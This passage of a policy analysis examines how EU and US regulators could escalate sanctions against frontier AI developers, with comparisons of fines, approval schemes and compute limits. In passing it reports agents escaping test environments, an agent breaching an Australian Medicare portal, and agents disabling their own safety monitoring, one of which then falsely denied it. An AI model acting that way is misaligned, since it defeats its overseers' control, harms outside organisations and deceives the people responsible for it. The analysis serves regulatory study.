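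The second argument looks stronger, because the Act already requires developers to notify the Commission of an advanced model while they are still developing it, so some duties apply before release. That does not settle whether a badly sealed test environment breaks Article 55, because the Act also exempts testing, and a court would have to reconcile that exemption with the early duties. The answer may also depend on the model, since the exemption would protect a company less if the agent was running on a model that customers could already use.

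If the testing exemption applies, the Commission has little power over the period in which the July incidents happened, however credible its threats are about released models. Even before a court decides whether it applies, a developer that expects to win this argument has less reason to fear a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic still answered the requests, perhaps to avoid a public fight or because they were unsure of their legal position. A false or incomplete answer could also have brought a separate fine.

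### How likely the next steps are

The AI Office has few staff for this work. In July it had 145, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. It is also setting up an EU centre for evaluating models, which it expects to be running in 2027. Until then it can appoint outside experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The EU could therefore plausibly evaluate one or two models thoroughly, but not every advanced model.

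American opposition may also discourage the Commission from using its powers. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. According to Bloomberg, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations further. But the Google fine shows that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company despite such opposition.

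In a July letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, arguing that the system's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the platforms' duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but fined no one in the first year. He says that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. This would be a procedure effect, possibly combined with a stronger belief in later fines. He does not measure how the platforms' conduct changed, so the precedent is better evidence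 of how the Commission behaves than of how companies respond.

### What developers have done differently

Six large developers signed the Code of Practice before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to punish. They may have been preparing for enforcement, or they may have wanted a simple way to show compliance with duties that already applied, or good relations with the Commission. Meta did not sign for a whole year, although non-signatories faced closer scrutiny under the guidelines, so the prospect of scrutiny did not persuade every company. If Meta signed now, soon after the first requests, that would be better evidence that the procedure affects developers than the six earlier signatures are.

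The training-data summaries are easier to judge because anyone can see whether a company has published one. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to comply and gave vague disclosures. More than 30 companies still had no detailed summary in late August, a year after the duty began. The legal duty, and the prospect of penalties becoming available after that first year, had not been enough to make them publish one.

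The Commission has not announced how many of these companies have since published a summary. Any that did so within weeks may not have known about the duty before, like many of the Californian contractors who had never held a lead-paint certificate. A company that waited until the Commission's deadline was more likely reacting to the procedure or to the possible fine. But each request both explained the duty and warned of fines, so the results will not cleanly separate the causes. The Commission could learn more by sending its reminders in random order and comparing the companies that had received one with those that had not yet.

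A detailed summary may also expose a developer to lawsuits, since one of its purposes is to help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work. Developers worried about this have a reason to publish vague summaries, so the number of published summaries could rise while they still contained little information. Similarly, American colleges improved their procedures for handling complaints without necessarily preventing more assaults.

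OpenAI's incident report in September is the most visible action that the AI Act clearly required. Companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. We therefore cannot tell whether the new powers made OpenAI report sooner. The earlier disclosures are even weaker evidence of the effect of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic made their July incidents public before the Commission could fine them, and JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that both also informed EU officials. Hugging Face already had its own evidence of the attack, which would have made silence difficult. Outside researchers published the RubyGems case four months after it happened, so companies' public disclosures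 were not a complete record.

Access to models changed more clearly. In the spring the EU was relying on offers from the companies, and by September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The timing is consistent with companies responding to the Commission's new right to demand access. However, Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before August, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen had by then said that access would become mandatory, so the offer may have anticipated the new powers. Companies also benefit when public agencies find weaknesses in their models. The EU's powers may have sped up access, but the available evidence is not enough to tell by how much.

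Evidence is thinnest on the most important change, whether developers have made it harder for agents to escape. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this but has not published their answers. Anthropic appears to have searched its old test runs because of the Hugging Face incident, not because of a letter from the Commission. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. A developer this worried would probably have tightened its test environments without the EU, and American officials were asking questions too.

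Regnier's threat of a recall has had no visible result so far. Google disclosed its own incident a week later, but nothing connects the two events, and press reports gave the company other reasons to disclose it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the Commission could help show whether its steps had an effect, if they give dates. Safeguards that either company introduced in July or August, before the requests about the escapes, cannot be a response to those requests. Changes made between the October requests and the November replies are more likely to be a response, although the companies would have had an interest in showing the Commission some improvement.

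If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, researchers will have a rough comparison, because all three signed the Code and all three had models that entered other organisations' systems during tests. A larger improvement at the two companies under investigation would suggest that formal proceedings have an effect beyond that of the incidents themselves. Researchers would need records of how each company isolates its tests, since the number of disclosed escapes could rise because a company under investigation looks harder for them. Google may also have received a request that has not been made public, and it could tighten its own tests after watching what happens to the other two. That second response would be general deterrence, and the comparison would then understate the effect of the proceedings.

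## Whether AI developers would respond in the same way

Graduated sanctions worked in the earlier cases under conditions that may not hold for AI developers. Regulators have to notice breaches, which Hadopi often failed to do. The early steps have to burden the target, as inspections did for American factories. The target has to believe the final penalty is possible, as Southern school districts did in 1966. Regulators also need time to go through the steps before serious harm occurs. The earlier cases hardly tested this last condition, because a budget deficit or a polluting plant does about the same damage each year.

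### American laws and bills

The European Commission can already fine AI developers and withdraw their models. No American federal law gives an agency comparable powers, but two large states have passed laws, and members of Congress have made three major proposals.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. Under the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a developer that fails to do either, or breaks its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, but the law has no series of escalating penalties.

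New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California had also backed away from larger fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used, and up to 30% for repeat violations. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

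*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the developer | Harshest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | State officials, from the developer's own reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
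| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | A new state office, from the developer's own reports | Fine of up to $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Private assessors with a government licence | Suspension of a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private assessors | Refusal of permission to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Order blocking or halting a model |

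The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed ladder. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), set out these steps for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years:

1. An assessor reports what the developer should correct. The developer has 14 days to answer, and within 30 days it must send the Commerce Department a summary that includes the assessor's opinion of its answer.
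2. The department can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.
3. The federal attorney general, or a state's, can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation.
4. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days at a time after a written finding.
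6. A developer that defies the order faces up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal charges if it does so wilfully.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

### Whether regulators notice breaches

A developer tests its models on its own computers, so regulators usually depend on the company or a victim to tell them what went wrong. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct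 effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website in May. This is probably the wiki incident that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, about four months later. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

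A factory that hides its emissions knows about them, but an AI developer sometimes does not know what its own systems are doing. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes firms can foresee and control the risks of what they do, and that autonomous agents weaken this assumption.

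On the other hand, there are very few developers to watch. Blundell and colleagues' study of air pollution covered more than 100,000 plants, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A regulator could put staff in each, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and that the American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes these methods for checking an international halt to AI research, but a national regulator could use them too.

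The 19 published cases also show that a company will sometimes disclose its failures when no law clearly requires it. Heavy fines could stop such disclosures, as Livernois and McKenna's model of self-reporting factories predicts. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by punishing a failure to report. But it also punishes developers that break their own safety frameworks, and an honest report might reveal such a violation.

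The federal bills differ on what developers would have to report. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control over a model is reportable even if nobody is harmed, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this to include every escape from a test environment. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the incident that prompted it.

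At present, regulators will probably hear about escapes that damage other organisations, though often months late. They have little chance of detecting failures that stay inside the company. Resident inspectors would help most with these internal failures, provided they could read the company's test records and not just its summaries.

### What the early steps cost a developer

In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to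 change the design of its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The warning is weak evidence of fear, because investors can sue a company over risks it left out, so any company selling shares has good reason to list everything that might go wrong. Still, a public listing should make investigations more expensive, because every formal step can move the share price, much as the Council's decisions seemed to move the interest rates that European governments pay. However, shareholders could not easily force a change of policy at Anthropic, because its structure gives them almost no control, according to Fortune's account of the filing.

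Fines are a small part of the burden for the largest developers. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The table shows how long a firm with that revenue would need to take in enough to cover the maximum fine under different rules.

| Rule | Fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
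| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violation | $30 million | 5.3 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 2.7 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order for 90 days | $900 million | 6.6 days |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The last figure is an upper estimate because, as Christoph explains, the AI Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, and OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The limit therefore lags far behind a fast-growing firm's income. The American limits are fixed. A $1 million fine is about 17 hours' income for a developer that only just falls under SB 53, while a fine of $1 million a day would take 73% of its revenue over a year. Flat fines therefore take the largest share of revenue from the smallest covered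 developers and very little from the largest, whose models are probably the most dangerous.

Fines alone would give developers little reason to care about these steps, but the study of air pollution suggests that they would face other losses too. Fines made up less than a third of what the most common type of plant lost as a serious violator. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns developers that a breach could lose them the public's good will. An investigation also takes up the time of the few people who understand how a company tests its models, and the company cannot quickly hire others like them.

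Legal bills alone would not change developers' behavior much, because even a bill of $50 million is less than nine hours' income. Delay could, because a developer that has to hold back a model while officials examine it may lose customers to a competitor. The early steps will therefore probably influence developers mainly when they slow a release or become public, and a private request for documents does neither.

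### Whether developers would believe in the last step

A developer has good reasons to doubt that a government would ever shut down its models. Hospitals, banks and government offices use them and would suffer along with the developer. A government may also fear falling behind China. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that stopping AI development is undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, also wants rules that do not weaken the United States against China. A developer may expect any government that reasons this way to back down.

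European regulators also have to consider the US government, which treats their penalties as attacks on American business. Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed the EU's unpredictable rules. A developer that left would lose its European customers, so the threat is credible for one new model but much less so for a company's whole business.

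Two governments have nevertheless imposed severe penalties. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within two days. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted by the end of the month. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a form for opting out of model training, and restored access on 28 April.

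The Italian order worked quickly, although the Garante started with a ban, which other regulators save for last. The changes were cheap, the authority had specified what it wanted, and OpenAI could win back its Italian users by complying. The case does not show that a ban would persuade a developer to make an expensive change, such as retraining a model. The order may have influenced other companies, since Google did not launch its chatbot Bard in the EU until July 2023, four months after the American and British launch. But Ireland's regulator was also questioning Google directly by then, which may explain the delay.

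Anthropic resisted the other penalty. In March 2026 the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. Anthropic responded to the designation by going to court.

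In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's influence over its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reports that the company asked on 13 October for a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

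The designation shows that an American government will hurt a leading developer despite the rivalry with China. The penalty was fairly easy to impose, because the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic cared about its conditions, had a good chance of winning in at least one court, and could keep selling to everyone else. Italy's demand of OpenAI was much easier to meet. As the formula for L implies, even a believable penalty won't make a developer comply if complying would hurt it more than the penalty would.

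The Pentagon case also resembles the freezes of university funds more than ordinary regulation. Anthropic lost business because it wanted to limit how its product could be used, although it had broken no public safety rule. A developer that sees companies penalized this way for political reasons has less reason to think that following the rules will protect it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem a little. It would make the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would give the developer a hearing and access to the courts.

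If developers want binding rules, as some say they do, a frightening final penalty might be unnecessary. OpenAI urged members of Congress in September to pass safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated privately would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Six weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to block unsafe models.

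Even a sincere developer needs to know that its competitors will face the same rules. Schiff calls this a collective action problem in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. A believable penalty could help willing developers slow down by assuring them that their competitors would have to do the same, though that assurance would not cover developers in China.

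On balance, developers have good reason to doubt that officials would impose a permanent ban, but much less reason to doubt that they would impose a short, narrow one. Italy's ban lasted four weeks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days. They could also be limited to particular uses or groups of customers, so officials could issue one without cutting off everyone who depends on the model.

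### Whether there is time to climb

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

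If this rate continues, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table applies that formula to several enforcement steps, including two older ones for comparison.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor's referral under the FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 2% |
| From the Medicare breach to the Australian government hearing of it | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
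| From the July escapes to the EU's expected proceedings | 5 to 6 months | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply | 18 months | 32 times |
| From the EU opening proceedings against X in 2023 to fining it in 2025 | 24 months | About 100 times |
| Average talks with school districts before formal proceedings | 33 months | More than 500 times |

The fifth row concerns the Digital Services Act, the precedent that Christoph recommends for AI. If the EU opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic when Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have moved faster than it did under that Act, but any fine would take more time. By the time a regulator proves that a model was unsafe, the developer may have replaced it several times.

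These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous. The trend might also slow. If it continued for 18 months from 27 hours, models could do tasks that would take a person about five months of full-time work, and nobody has observed a model doing that.

A stronger reply is that the regulator is trying to influence a company, and companies change much more slowly than models. If OpenAI learns from an investigation to seal its test environments properly, the lesson applies to its next model too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly argues that rules should apply to the firm and its practices, because developers update their models almost weekly. The FRONTIER Act does some of this, because its emergency orders would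 still apply to a model after later modifications and would bind the company's affiliates.

This reply works for carelessness that a company can correct after a minor incident, but not for a first breach that causes irreversible harm. Nobody can recall model weights that a thief has copied, and a fine does not help the victims of a biological weapon. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. Baldwin and Black had already made an exception to gradual escalation for regulators that guard against catastrophes.

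So far the known incidents have been frequent and mostly limited in damage, which is the kind a ladder of sanctions can handle. Each one gives the regulator a chance to act before something worse happens. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so an escape like the Medicare breach would probably bring a report and perhaps a fine. The regulator would need to use the lower steps promptly for these early warnings to have any effect.

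New laws also arrive slowly. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the act passed, officials would have another 180 days to write its main rules. The SAFE AI Act deals with the delay partly by making the power to halt a model available almost immediately, while most of its other measures wait 18 months. Until then, the act would provide the final penalty and almost no milder ones, the arrangement Braithwaite thought least credible.

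### Daily fines and automatic triggers

A fine that grows every day gives a developer a reason to comply quickly. Suppose a developer earning $50 billion a year expects a new model to raise its revenue by 5%, or about $6.8 million a day, but the law requires it to do something before release. If it breaks the law and pays $1 million a day, it is $5.8 million a day ahead. If it pays $10 million a day, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for defying an emergency order, it loses $3.2 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act's limit for ordinary violations, $2 million a day, is less than the added revenue, while its limit for defying an emergency order, $20 million a day, is more. Profit from the new model would be smaller than revenue, so a somewhat lower fine might be enough.

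New York's daily fine is too small to put much pressure on a large developer. A developer that fails to file its disclosures pays $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). For a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of those fines costs less than four minutes' revenue. Daily fines also do little about a breach that ends quickly. If an AI agent escapes and returns within hours, the developer owes one day's fine. Daily fines work best for missing documents, ignored recommendations and defied orders.

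Automatic triggers, such as the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral, deal with a different weakness, the regulator's reluctance to escalate. American banking law has long used capital levels as triggers, and accountants can check a bank's capital. AI has no equivalent measure yet. A regulator could use the length of task a model can complete, or its score on a hacking test, but METR warns that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Developers would also have a reason to keep the measured number just below the trigger, much as European governments facing a fine gave the Commission information that made its forecasts too optimistic.

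Discretion tends to reappear at another step, as it did when the European Commission declined to propose budget fines in 2016. Under the FRONTIER Act the referral would be compulsory, but the Secretary would still decide whether to issue an order. The developer would also hire the assessor that makes the referral, and the assessor could lose a client by reporting it. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry.

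An automatic delay might work better than a penalty that a regulator must decide to impose. Amodei's proposals include a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help develop its successor. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in that period. The delay would apply to every developer without any finding of fault, though a regulator would need to know what companies were doing with their internal models.

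### Approval before release

If developers need permission to release a model, a developer that withholds documents postpones its own income. Delay then hurts the developer instead of the public, and the regulator no longer has to make a threat. The MONITOR Act would introduce such a system. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the president's order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing.

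The effect of an approval requirement depends heavily on what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The American AI Security Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so an understaffed agency would approve models by doing nothing. If a missed deadline blocked the release instead, the same shortage would delay safe models and put pressure on the agency to approve them without proper review. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the strength of approval depends on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, can keep up with new models. There are about five leading developers to examine, so adequate staffing looks achievable.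 This suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

Approval before release would not have prevented the July escapes, because they happened during tests. The SAFE AI Act goes further by requiring tests before a company deploys a model internally. Even that might be too late if the model is dangerous during testing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they approve rocket launches and some biological experiments. This would be practical for the biggest runs, which Belfield expected each company to do only once or twice a year, but it would do less about the frequent smaller updates.

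### Milder last steps

Belfield also proposes a penalty that would hurt a developer without cutting off its customers. Governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the large numbers of advanced chips that training requires. A company that refused could keep running its existing models but would struggle to train its next one.

A limit on computing power may deter a developer more than a ban would, even if the ban would cost it more. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, withdrawing all its models for three months would cost about $12.5 billion. If the developer puts the chance of that at 1%, its expected loss is $125 million. If a limit on computing power would cost it $2 billion and it puts the chance at 25%, its expected loss is $500 million. These probabilities are invented, but the expected loss from the limit is larger as long as the developer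 thinks the limit is more than about six times as likely as the ban.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs they use for development. A regulator could tighten these limits gradually, so the last step would become a series of smaller ones.

Limits on computing power also have weaknesses. Large developers already own many chips, so a rule about buying more would take time to have an effect, and a limit on their use would require officials to monitor activity inside the data centres. Scher cites research finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models could be developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight advanced chips. A developer under a limit could therefore keep improving its methods, although it would need far more computing power to test many of them at full scale.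 A limit would also slow the developer relative to competitors in China, so the political objection to a ban also applies, in a weaker form.

Ball proposes that developers could choose to accept oversight from private bodies authorised by the government, and in return gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that broke the rules could lose that protection, which would give officials a final penalty that requires no prohibition. They could find it easier to impose than a shutdown, since customers would keep their service and the developer would only face the same courts as everyone else. However, a developer that expected few lawsuits would have little to lose. The scheme would also leave out harm that a company's own agents cause when they escape. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for such harm, whether or not they had agreed to oversight.
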